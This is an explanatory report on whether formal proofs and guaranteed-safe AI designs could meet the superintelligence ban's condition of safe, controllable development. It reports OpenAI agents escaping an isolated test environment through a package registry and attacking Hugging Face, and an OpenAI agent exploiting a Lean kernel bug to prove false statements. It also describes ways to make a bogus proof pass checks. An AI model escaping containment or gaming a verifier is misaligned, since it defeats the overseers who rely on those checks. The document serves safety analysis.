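# Formal proofs and guaranteed-safe AI as evidence for lifting a superintelligence ban

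## The condition for lifting the ban, and what a formal proof is

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence public petition, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Development would stay banned until scientists had reached a broad consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supported it. A formal proof is one kind of evidence that might produce such a consensus. It is a mathematical argument, which a computer can check line by line, that an AI system stays within a written limit. How far such a proof could go towards lifting the ban depends on what it proves and about what.

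### The Statement and its standing

The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published the petition on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg reported it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and political figures as far apart as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon. The count soon passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The petition's website later listed a total of 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

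In a US poll that the institute published alongside the petition, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the 5% figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, and the 64% figure is the relevant one for the petition, because a person can dislike unregulated development without opposing superintelligence itself.

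The word "proof" does not occur in the petition, though people on both sides soon argued as if it did. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the early exchanges. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and the best-known critic, said he would have kept silent about a plain "never". The "until proven safe" part troubled him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Another commentator replied that developers can prove safety before they build. thezvi, who signed, doubted that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and expected people to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most technologies. These arguments all concern a stricter condition than the petition's. Scientists could reach a consensus without any proof, and a flawless proof of the wrong statement might not convince them.

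Lawmakers have since taken up the ban, mostly without its conditions. A member of the House of Lords repeated both conditions in a January 2026 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), as part of another open appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. But Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress in September 2026 that would prohibit superintelligence permanently, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Only the bill's pause on other advanced AI is temporary, and it would end once a new federal department has written safety rules. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also mentions no finding that would end the ban. The bill sets a lower bar for what counts as superintelligence, too. Sanders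 and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

A safety certificate would fit most naturally in the bill's lower tier. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms in this tier would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Few expect the bill to pass a Republican Congress, and President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the bill's list of forbidden "precursor" traits already fits AI in use. It also reports that in November Casar floated a narrower bill for the next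 Congress, against AI that designs and builds better AI. Casar described that restriction as lasting until there is better control of the situation, which brings back a condition of sorts but doesn't specify what would satisfy it.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026, drawn up by the campaign group ControlAI. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it, but the government called it the wrong approach. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, ministers are leaving room for narrower measures on national security. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members rarely become law. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*,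 has no clause that would lift the ban once there was scientific agreement or public support. A developer on trial for intentional development could not use voluntary safety codes as a defence, though the court would consider any steps to limit the risk when sentencing. The draft defines a superintelligence system as one that can seriously damage national security because of its capabilities to neutralise or circumvent the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. A developer with a convincing proof that a system cannot do this might argue that it falls outside the definition. The developer would still have to comply with the draft's separate rules on precursors, which make automated AI research and development an offence in itself and require precautions against improving skills such as cyberattack.

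The conditional ban is still a demand from campaigners and signatories, and no legislature has adopted a procedure for deciding when its first condition is met. Some campaigners now emphasize speed. In the TIME article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act immediately rather than wait for another warning shot.

### Why proof appeals

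Regulators usually judge a dangerous technology by its record. An aircraft type accumulates flight hours, and a drug meant for wide use is usually tested on thousands of people before millions take it. The petition rules this out for superintelligence because it requires the consensus before the system is built. Weaker systems have a record, but nobody knows how much of it would apply to a system that outperforms every human. That record is also not reassuring. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points to acknowledgements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had hacked into other companies' systems.

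The obvious substitute for a formal proof is testing before release. Each test shows only what a system did in one case. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n, so 3,000 clean passes support a rate under one in a thousand. This inference also requires the test cases to be representative of the cases the system will meet in use, but for a superintelligence the worrying situations are the ones nobody thought to test. A bound of one in a thousand is also too weak when a single failure could be irreversible.

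The signatories ask for more than a low failure rate. In the institute's press release, Hardin quotes Bengio, who wants AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, who wants developers to know that the technology cannot escape human control. Both requirements cover every case. A finite set of tests does not establish that something holds in an unlimited number of cases, but a proof can, and it can do so from the design alone, before anyone switches the system on.

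### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

A formal proof is a list of statements in an artificial language with exact grammar. Each statement must be an axiom (a starting assumption that the system of logic permits), an explicit premise, or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier statements. For example, one rule permits the statement "Q" once "P" and "if P then Q" are on the list. The last statement is the theorem. Proofs in mathematics journals leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, whereas a formal proof includes every step.

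Because the rules are fixed, a computer can check every line of a proof without interpreting the symbols. The program that does this, called a proof checker, accepts or rejects the whole proof. Its core, the kernel, can be small enough for a few experts to read in full.

Finding a proof is usually harder than checking one. If ten moves are possible at each step and the shortest proof takes fifty steps, a blind search may have to try up to 10^50 sequences, while a checker has to inspect only fifty lines. Checking a written proof also always finishes, whereas Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether a proof exists.

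This asymmetry is the main reason people connect proofs with superintelligence. People can check a proof without trusting, or even understanding, whoever found it. An AI system could use a vast amount of computation to find a proof, and a simple program could still catch any false step.

### A tank, a valve and a limit

A small example shows the remaining parts. A controller opens or shuts a valve that lets water into a tank. Write L(t) for the level in centimetres after t minutes. Three lines describe the tank:

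1. L(0) = 50.
2. If the valve is open during the minute after t, then L(t+1) ≤ L(t) + 4.
3. If the valve is shut during that minute, then L(t+1) ≤ L(t).

These lines are the world model, a mathematical description of how the controller's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification is the mathematical statement of what must or must not happen, here that L(t) ≤ 100 for every t. The controller opens the valve only when the level is 96 or less.

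There are infinitely many minutes, so nobody can check them one at a time. A proof can instead use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The candidate here is "the level is at most 100". It holds at the start, since 50 ≤ 100. Suppose it holds at minute t. If the level is 96 or less, the valve may be open, and by line 2 the next level is at most 96 + 4 = 100. If the level is above 96, the controller keeps the valve shut, and by line 3 the next level is no higher than the present one, which is at most 100. In both cases the condition holds at minute t+1. By the rule of induction (if a statement is true of 0, and its being true of any number makes it true of the next, then it is true of all natural numbers), the condition holds at every minute.

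The argument relies only on the controller's one rule. Below 96, the controller may open or shut the valve freely, and it may be a simple switch or a program that no one understands. People hope that proofs about advanced AI can work the same way.

Invariants are not always so easy to find. Suppose the valve responds a minute late, so that an order at minute t takes effect only in the minute after t+1. A level of at most 100 no longer guarantees a level of at most 100 a minute later, because if the valve is still open at 100, the level could rise to 104. The designer needs a more cautious rule and a stronger invariant. One rule that works is to order the valve open only at 92 or below. The invariant is then that the level is at most 100 *and* that whenever the valve is open the level is at most 96. Thinking of the second clause takes some ingenuity, but checking that it works takes only a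 few additions. An open valve raises the level from at most 96 to at most 100, and a shut one does not raise it. If the valve is open in the next minute, the order was given at 92 or below, so the level is at most 96 when that minute begins.

The verifier establishes the link between system, model and specification. It may produce a plain proof, as here, or a bound on a probability. Suppose line 2 were only nearly reliable, and the chance of the model's lines failing in any given minute was at most one in a million. The chance of an overflow within a day (1,440 minutes) would then be at most about 0.0014, but the same reasoning gives a bound of about 0.53 for a year. Both bounds are mathematically correct, but the yearly one is nearly worthless as a guarantee. Designs that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier to give a quantitative guarantee are called guaranteed-safe AI.

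A proof about symbols holds for a running machine only if everything it relies on works as the proof assumes. This trusted base consists of the checker and its axioms, the compiler that turns the controller's program into machine code, the processor, the gauge that reports the level, and the wire to the valve. If the gauge sticks at 90, the real controller keeps filling the tank, even though the proof is still correct.

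### What the tank proof does not settle

A person chose the limit of 100. If the tank wall has a crack at 80, the controller floods the room while still meeting its specification. The specification also covers only whole minutes, so a surge to 103 that subsides between them does not violate it. A controller that never opens the valve also meets the specification, even though the boiler downstream runs dry. A proof checker cannot detect any of these failures, because it compares proofs with rules and has no access to what the tank's owner wanted. For a superintelligence, somebody would have to express "safely and controllably" as a formal condition, as L(t) ≤ 100 is for the tank.

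The proof also does not establish that the tank behaves as the three lines describe. Suppose the first controller, with its threshold of 96, runs a tank with the slow valve. If the level starts at 50 with the valve open and rises by the full 4 centimetres a minute, it reaches 94 after eleven minutes, and the controller orders the valve open again. After twelve minutes the level is 98 and the controller orders the valve shut, but this is a minute too late to stop the level reaching 102 after thirteen. Every line of the original proof is still valid, and the checker would accept it again, so rechecking could not reveal the fault. A twelve-minute trial on the real tank would also have missed it, but a thirteen-minute trial would have exposed it. A proof does not make tests redundant, because tests show how the real system behaves, even though they cover few cases.

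Other parts of the plant can also make a proof's assumptions false. Suppose a second tank draws on the same water main and has its own controller, with its own correct proof from the same three lines. When the first valve shuts, pressure in the main rises, and the second tank gains 7 centimetres a minute instead of the 4 assumed in its model. Its controller opens the valve at 96, as its rule permits, and a minute later the level is 103.

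## Deciding what the proof must be about

The tank proof covered one rule in one controller, so its subject was clear. An AI developer has more choice about what to prove. A certificate might cover the servers the AI runs on, one program the AI wrote, or the trained network itself, and the developer could truthfully call any such certificate a proof of safety. Whoever judges the certificate must first find out what it covers and what it rules out.

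### The definition of guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defined the family of designs to which most such certificates would belong. Three of the co-authors, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, also stand behind the petition. For the combination of world model, specification and verifier, the definition sets three criteria:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society is willing to bear, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
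2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee (a proof, a bound on a probability, or something comparable) that the AI system satisfies the specification according to the world model.
3. The world model includes every potential future effect of the AI system and its surroundings that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates these effects.

The tank model overestimated in this sense. It allowed a rise of up to 4 centimetres a minute, so if the real valve adds only 3, the proof is overcautious but not wrong. The model failed the third criterion because it left out pressure in the shared water main, which affected the level. An engineer can find that kind of omission by following the pipes. For a system that outperforms every human, the relevant effects include what it might persuade people to do and what it might invent. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for as much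 detail as the specification and the intended use require, not a complete model of the world, but a specification as broad as "no serious harm to people" requires a great deal of detail.

The definition sets no condition on how developers made the AI, which may remain a black box. What varies is the strength of the verifier, and for this there is a scale:

| Level | What the verifier delivers |
|---|---|
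| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests: ad hoc (1), standardised (2), or generated at random from templates (3) |
| 4–5 | Fuzzing, in which a program hunts for inputs that make the system fail, from outside (4) or with a view of its internal states (5) |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever (6), combined with the internal view (7) |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much is still uncovered when the search stops |
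| 9 | A bound that the true probability of failure does not exceed, including proofs that this probability is zero, all according to the world model |
| 10 | The same as level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. There is a large difference between levels 7 and 8. At level 7, a search would cover everything given infinite time, but the examiner can't tell how much it has missed when it stops, whereas at level 8 the examiner knows how much is left. The label "guaranteed-safe" doesn't show that a method reaches level 8, because the definition also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit, which belong at levels 6 and 7. The step from 9 to 10 matters less for formal proofs, because nobody has to read a million-line proof if they can read the checker, which may need only a few hundred lines.

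The scale measures how far one can rely on a bound, and a reliable bound can still be useless. The yearly overflow risk of 0.53 from the tank example is a level 9 result. Nor does a high level make the subject of the proof any more important: a level 10 proof about a door lock is still about a door lock. (Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications and world models on scales of their own.)

### The software and hardware around the AI

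Ordinary software and hardware are the easiest things to prove something about, because people wrote the programs and designed the circuits. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want such proofs for everything a dangerous AI would need to use. They call a system provably compliant if it provably meets a formal specification, whether it is software, hardware, a social arrangement or a mixture. Their examples include a lock that opens only for a correct key and a GPU (the kind of chip that runs AI) that refuses any program without a proof of compliance. Secure hardware would also enforce what they call provable contracts, checking each sensitive action against a formal rule before it happens. Other contracts would control who may change the rules, for instance by a fixed voting procedure.

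They apply this to a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and release a virus. The design software would not produce a molecule without a proof that it is safe for humans, and the data centre would not run an uncertified AI. The DNA synthesiser and the drones meant to spread the virus would not start without proofs of their own. Nobody needs to know what the AI wants for this scheme to work. The difficulty is defining "safe" in each rule, since proving that a molecule is safe for humans requires a formal account of human biology.

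A case from July 2026 shows how a proof about an AI's surroundings could be useful. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (logicians' shorthand for a claim about every case and a claim that some case exists), recount how OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment through the registry that supplied software packages, which had a restricted connection to the internet. Some 700 agents then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities. A monitor contains a program only if every path out passes through it, and a claim about every path calls for a proof.

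Even perfect containment of a superhuman system would guarantee only so much. If the system is to be useful, people will read its answers and act on them, and a proof of containment does not cover the harm this could cause. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect AI to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they would use contracts built into hardware to restrict what people could otherwise be talked into doing.

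They also claim that this is the only path to controlled AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas). They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, that a powerful enough AI may well find that way, and that a malicious one will use it. They reject evidence short of proof because an adversary can manufacture evidence.

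In principle, the reasoning holds for a finite machine, because a complete list of the states it can reach would settle the question. But a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2^n states, and Kang and Kim point out that nobody could carry out such a check on a real computer. A safe system may therefore have a proof that no one will ever find, so the lack of a known proof does not show that there is a flaw. The theorem also applies only to the formal description of the machine, which may not cover an attacker who tampers with the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this, and their list of unsolved problems includes proving that tampering would be detected under every physically possible attack. But the belief that their formal model matches the chip would still rest on measurements, which are ordinary evidence rather than proof. Both later co-wrote the 2024 framework, which makes the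 milder claim that the approach may be necessary and should be used alongside other methods.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

One can also leave the AI as it is and check what it produces. This idea is older than modern AI. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula considered how a computer can run a stranger's program at full speed and still be certain that it will do no damage. The answer that Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, worked out was to leave the hard part to the sender:

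1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. Its rules list the permitted operations and a condition for each, for example that a program may read a memory location only if the address is valid. An interface lays down what holds when the program starts and what must hold when it finishes.
2. The sender translates the program into machine code and supplies an invariant for each loop.
3. A mechanical procedure works backwards through the instructions and collects what must be true before each one. The result is a formula, the verification condition. If the formula has a proof, the program obeys the policy.
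4. The sender finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the code.
5. The receiver computes the formula again, from the code that actually arrived, and checks that the attached proof proves it.
6. If the check succeeds, the receiver runs the program as often as it likes, with no further safety checks along the way.

In one of Necula's examples, the program adds up the numbers in a list. The loop invariant is that one processor register holds a list of the expected kind and another holds an integer. The verification condition requires that the invariant hold when the loop begins, that each pass preserve it, and that the result be an integer when the loop ends. This follows the same pattern as the tank proof, but for machine code.

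The receiver needs to trust only the policy and the simple checking procedure, not signatures or reputations. If someone alters the program on the way, the formula changes and the old proof will usually fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy. With this approach, Necula's packet filters, small programs that pick out network traffic inside an operating system, ran ten times faster than equivalents in the usual interpreted language, which checks every memory access as it happens.

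Necula thought this way of producing proofs was unlikely to scale to realistic programs, because finding loop invariants is hard in general. He expected more from compilers that generate a proof while they translate the code. AI systems that write both the program and the proof are a newer approach to the same problem, and the receiver's side of the scheme works the same way when the sender is a superintelligence. But Necula's policies were about memory and data types, so a program could satisfy them and still compute the design of a weapon.

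### The gatekeeper

To rule out harm in the world, the check has to include a world model. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, planned this for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The "gatekeeper" workflow that Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes produces an AI controller for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid:

1. AI models of roughly human ability help people write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of acceptable risk. They draw on discussions with the people affected, on scientists and on data. People audit every change.
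2. A stronger AI, possibly far beyond human level, undergoes further training that turns it into a controller whose behaviour is easier to verify.
3. An AI searches for a proof that, for every starting condition in a broad family, the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below the limit.
4. A proof checker, which has itself undergone formal verification, examines the proof. Only if it accepts does the controller go into use.

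A whole controller passes this gate and then acts by itself. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more general setup, in which the AI has no direct contact with the world and the verifier must approve every output, either before deployment or while the system runs. An output may be as small as one instruction or as large as a machine that will run for a year, and the proof has to cover more as the output gets larger.

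Finding proofs was once the most obvious obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested using an AI that learns only from mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a theorem prover. Developers could build such a system under the ban because it would lack most other skills and so would not be a superintelligence in the petition's sense. Finding proofs has since become less of an obstacle. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and Kang and Kim note that many came with versions that the proof checker Lean can read.

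Yet the gatekeeper's main sponsor, ARIA, has changed its plans. Dalrymple had hoped to build a global scientific consensus that this path to advanced AI was feasible, fast enough and profitable enough for rival developers to agree to follow it. ARIA set aside £18m for a non-profit body that would develop the machine learning for a general-purpose version. In May 2026 Ammann, his successor as programme director, judged in a new version of the plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that a timely international consensus had become less likely. The programme cancelled that arm and moved the £18m into tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof, to be used first in cybersecurity. It cited the pace of AI progress and the poorer prospects of agreement, so the decision does not show that the design fails. But the programme has so far produced no demonstration of a general gatekeeper that could be used to argue for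 lifting the ban.

### Answers that come with a proof

For questions with a definite right answer, a world model is unnecessary. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to answer a question and then convince a verification program that the answer is right. The program may ask several rounds of questions, partly at random, before it accepts or rejects. People write this program by hand for one particular task, and they prove that it has two properties:

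- Completeness: some honest prover exists that always convinces the program of the correct answer, whatever the input.
- Soundness: for every input, every wrong answer and every possible prover, the program accepts with probability at most *s*.

Soundness holds even against a prover that knows the program in full and has unlimited computing power. This matters for superintelligence because greater intelligence doesn't improve a model's chance of passing off a wrong answer. If *s* is too large, the verifier can repeat the exchange with fresh random questions. Ten rounds reduce an *s* of one half to less than one in a thousand.

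The trained model has a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average. If it convinces the verifier on a share β of inputs from some distribution, it is correct on at least β − *s* of them, so with β = 95% and *s* = 1% it is correct on at least 94%. This average can fall sharply when the inputs change. The model then fails to prove its answers, but the verifier still rejects the wrong ones.

Amit and colleagues tried this with a small task, in which a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and proves its answer. Such answers are easy to prove. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6 is enough to prove it. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The verifier only has to check that the equation is true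 and that 6 divides both numbers.

The guarantee depends on a verifier that carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) addresses the problem that a person questioning a model may make mistakes. Even exact checking would establish only that an answer is correct, not that it is safe, so a correct answer to the question of how to make a virus spread faster would pass. Using the method to prove safety would require a definition of "safe" precise enough for a program to test claims about it.

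### The AI model itself

Containment and a gate work only where someone has installed them. A thief who copies a network's weights, the numbers set by training, can run the network without either safeguard, but a property proved of the network itself would still hold for the copy. The strongest such proof would show that no input can make the network behave in a forbidden way.

This is also the hardest kind of proof to obtain. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models far too messy to verify easily, and expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will mostly not be neural networks. They argue that networks are good at learning, but that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. They therefore propose that AI extract the algorithm and rewrite it as proof-carrying code. People would stay in charge of the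 specification, with help from AI, and AI would not be allowed to write the proof checker. They concede that timing is a problem, because an AI that can turn all its own knowledge into code may already have to be an AGI. Their alternative is to have other AI tools analyze the network from outside.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a related approach: extracting an understandable policy from the network and proving things about it directly. This may help where nobody can build a good enough world model. But the policy can be more complicated than the world it acts in. A strong chess policy, for example, is longer than the rules of chess, which fit on a page. Although no general method can decide for every program whether it is safe, proofs about particular programs remain possible.

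### The form of the claim

A certificate that makes an absolute claim rules out all failure, but only within its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to convert this into a claim about reality. If a proof covers n steps and the chance of the world model being wrong is at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, that bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps and about 37% for a million. The proof doesn't supply ε, which has to be estimated from evidence about the model. A certificate of "certain" safety should therefore include that estimate, since over long periods a small ε may matter more than the proof.

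A probabilistic claim must state its unit, such as a single deployment. Dalrymple's plan gives the example of a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If that limit applies to each deployment, 10,000 deployments could together produce one such case on average. That may be acceptable for a local accident, but it is plainly unacceptable for the loss of human control. An examiner therefore has to ask what unit the limit applies to and how many times the system will take the risk it permits.

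Claims also differ in how long a period they cover. A guarantee for all time is the strongest, but few world models stay accurate for that long. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deployment for a fixed period, after which the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period makes the proof easier but can make the claim misleading. In the example of the tank with the slow valve, the level after twelve minutes was 98, so a twelve-minute guarantee would have been true, but by then nothing could prevent the overflow a minute later. A time-limited guarantee therefore needs to include that a safe shutdown is still possible when the period ends. This can require a trustworthy backup, since switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, is unsafe without one.

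The distinction that matters most for the ban is between claims about outputs and claims about outcomes. A claim about outputs relates what goes into a system to what comes out, for example that a small change to a picture never changes the label the system gives it. Such a claim needs no world model, so it is easier to prove and to trust. But Dalrymple notes that no claim about physical safety can take this form. Whether a sentence, a molecule or an instruction to a power station does harm depends on what happens after the system produces it. A claim about outcomes covers those effects, but it depends on a world model to predict them.

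The petition asks for development that is safe and controllable. Measured against that, the typical claims come out as follows:

| Claim, assuming it is true | Bearing on the ban |
|---|---|
| Nobody can log in to the AI's servers without valid credentials | Too weak alone, since authorised users can still pass on harmful output, but any containment needs it |
| A program written by the AI reads only valid memory | Too weak, since the program may serve any purpose |
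| The verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer | Too weak, since correct answers can be dangerous |
| A controller keeps a power grid within limits for a month, except with a stated small probability | Supports that one use, but not superintelligence in general |
| Everything the system does passes through the gate, and what passes keeps the total risk of catastrophe below an agreed limit while people can still shut it down | Bears directly on both conditions, safety and control |
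| No input makes the model act to cause serious harm or resist shutdown | Bears directly, if someone can define the terms |

Even a proof of the right kind of claim may come too late. The petition would ban development as well as release, and a network's weights exist only after training, so someone would have to build the superintelligence before anyone could prove a claim about its specific weights. Engineers can verify a gate and its surroundings before training begins, but these proofs would have to hold during training and testing too, because OpenAI's agents broke out during an evaluation. A proof about the model could come early enough only if it held for any weights that a given training method can produce, or if developers wrote the system as ordinary code together with its proof. Kang and Kim similarly advise designing any system that contains an AI agent from the start so that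 its safety is proved before deployment.

### Four conditions that a checked proof leaves open

Suppose that a developer presents a proof of the right claim about the right object, and the checker accepts it. By Kang and Kim's analysis, the real system is then safe only if four further conditions hold, none of which the proof establishes. They can serve as the examiner's checklist:

1. **The verifier is sound.** It accepts only genuine proofs.
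2. **The theory is consistent.** The axioms and rules do not allow anyone to prove a contradiction.
3. **The definitions are adequate.** The formal statement of safety means what people mean by safety.
4. **The schema is adequate.** The schema is the list of what each symbol stands for in the real world, and the deployed system must do nothing that the mathematical model cannot do.

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Lean's developers fixed several in 2026, and an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into working proofs of a false statement. The consistency of the underlying theory is a smaller worry. If the theory is consistent, any theorem it proves of the form "no run ever violates the limit" is true. If such a theorem were false, some run would violate the limit, and a record of that run would amount to a proof that the system is unsafe, so the theory would prove both a statement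 and its opposite. No consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some trust is still necessary, but every proof in the theory shares this one assumption, and logicians have studied it for a century.

A new specification has no such record. The checker would accept a proof that a program satisfies a formula called "no escape" even if the formula left out half the ways of escaping. People have to read the formula and compare it with what they meant. Ammann expects this work to become more important as AI takes over the search for proofs, because trust will then depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

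The fourth condition has no counterpart in pure mathematics, where theorems are not deployed as systems. OpenAI's July tests treated the registry as a channel for fetching software packages, but the real registry could also send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim conclude that a proof about the tested model would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped. The examiner also needs grounds to believe that the proof applies to the version of the system on offer. For a sandbox, the examiner must compare the channels and the events that count as an escape with reality, while a claim about everything a superintelligence might bring about requires checking every term in the world model.

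## Checking the proof and the software it covers

The soundness of the verifier is the easiest to examine of the four conditions that a checked proof leaves open. Much of the work is mechanical, and none of it depends on predicting what a superintelligence would do. The examiner also has to check whether the machine runs the same software that the theorem describes. Experience with verified software suggests that most errors occur where the proof depends on something unproved, such as the compiler, the operating system or the wording of the theorem, and far fewer occur in the reasoning itself.

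### The examiner's procedure

The developer who submits a certificate has an interest in its acceptance, and an AI may have written the proof. The examiner should therefore allow for a dishonest proof, and do four things:

1. Run the check again on a separate computer, with the current version of the checker and at least one other checker that different people wrote.
2. List the axioms and unproved assumptions behind the theorem.
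3. Confirm that the program in the theorem is the program in use, down to the version and the processor.
4. Write out the trusted base and ask for evidence about each item on it.

A fresh check matters because a success message from the usual tools can mean very little. For *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a little-known author named Sonny wrote seven tiny files for the proof checker Lean. All seven build successfully, though five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and another counts 1 as a prime number. One file skips Lean's kernel, and only a recheck exposes the trick. Two others use an added axiom or a placeholder for a missing proof, which show up when Lean prints the theorem's axioms. Three others pass every automatic check, including one by a separate kernel written in Rust, because the trick is in the definitions, which a person has to read.

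Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms, so any other axiom on the printed list needs an explanation. In the Lean community's chat, Rute (2025) estimated that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. By that estimate, ten added axioms make it about a thousand times harder. The list also leaves out premises that are part of the theorem, and Rute mentions that these can contradict each other. For example, a claim about all tanks whose level is both above and below 100 is trivially true because no such tanks exist, and the checker will accept it without listing any extra axioms.

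Even honest authors fail parts of this examination. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, reports its authors' examination of their own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files prove, and two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. Eight theorems now depended on an extra axiom, although nobody had edited them, because the proof of a library result they used had changed. A certificate should therefore name the exact release of every tool. The questions for the examination came from Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which notes that nobody had yet run such tests systematically on OpenAI's October release, where about 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code.

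Matching the theorem to the program takes more judgement. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the fixes but point out that such a proof covers only the formal version the AI wrote. If that version leaves out a fault, the proof cannot reveal it. A proof about compiled code avoids this problem, and the examiner can then check that the installed program has the same cryptographic fingerprint as the file the proof covers. In Necula's scheme, the receiver goes further and computes the formula from the code it received.

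The Ethereum Foundation's review of a proof about SP1, a system for showing cryptographically that a program ran correctly, is a worked example of how to examine a trusted base. SP1's developers had listed assumptions that most such projects share, including that Lean's kernel is correct and that they had translated the official description of the processor correctly. They had also listed assumptions specific to SP1: that the mechanism joining results about separate components works, that memory is consistent, and that certain lookup tables are right. The reviewers then went through the code to catalogue what it assumes and what it proves. The assumptions specific to SP1 deserve more scrutiny than the shared ones, because few people outside the project have had a reason to test them.

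### Flaws in the proof checker

In December 2025 the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that the small size of the proof checker makes it virtually impossible to slip an invalid proof past it. But Lean accepted an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, which Ramana Kumar published on 25 July 2026. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians expect this to be true, and no genuine disproof exists.

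In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the bug to the kernel's handling of data types that contain collections of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. When the kernel processed certain definitions of this kind, it dropped some parameters before checking them. An ill-formed expression in one of those parameters was enough to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a small example on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour after the report.

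More worryingly, an independent checker, nanoda, had accepted the same proof. It examined the expression that Lean skipped, but it had an unrelated flaw, which its developer had fixed a week before the report about Lean. The version that accepted Kumar's repository predated that fix. A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's flaw because its code for handling these definitions was ported from Lean.

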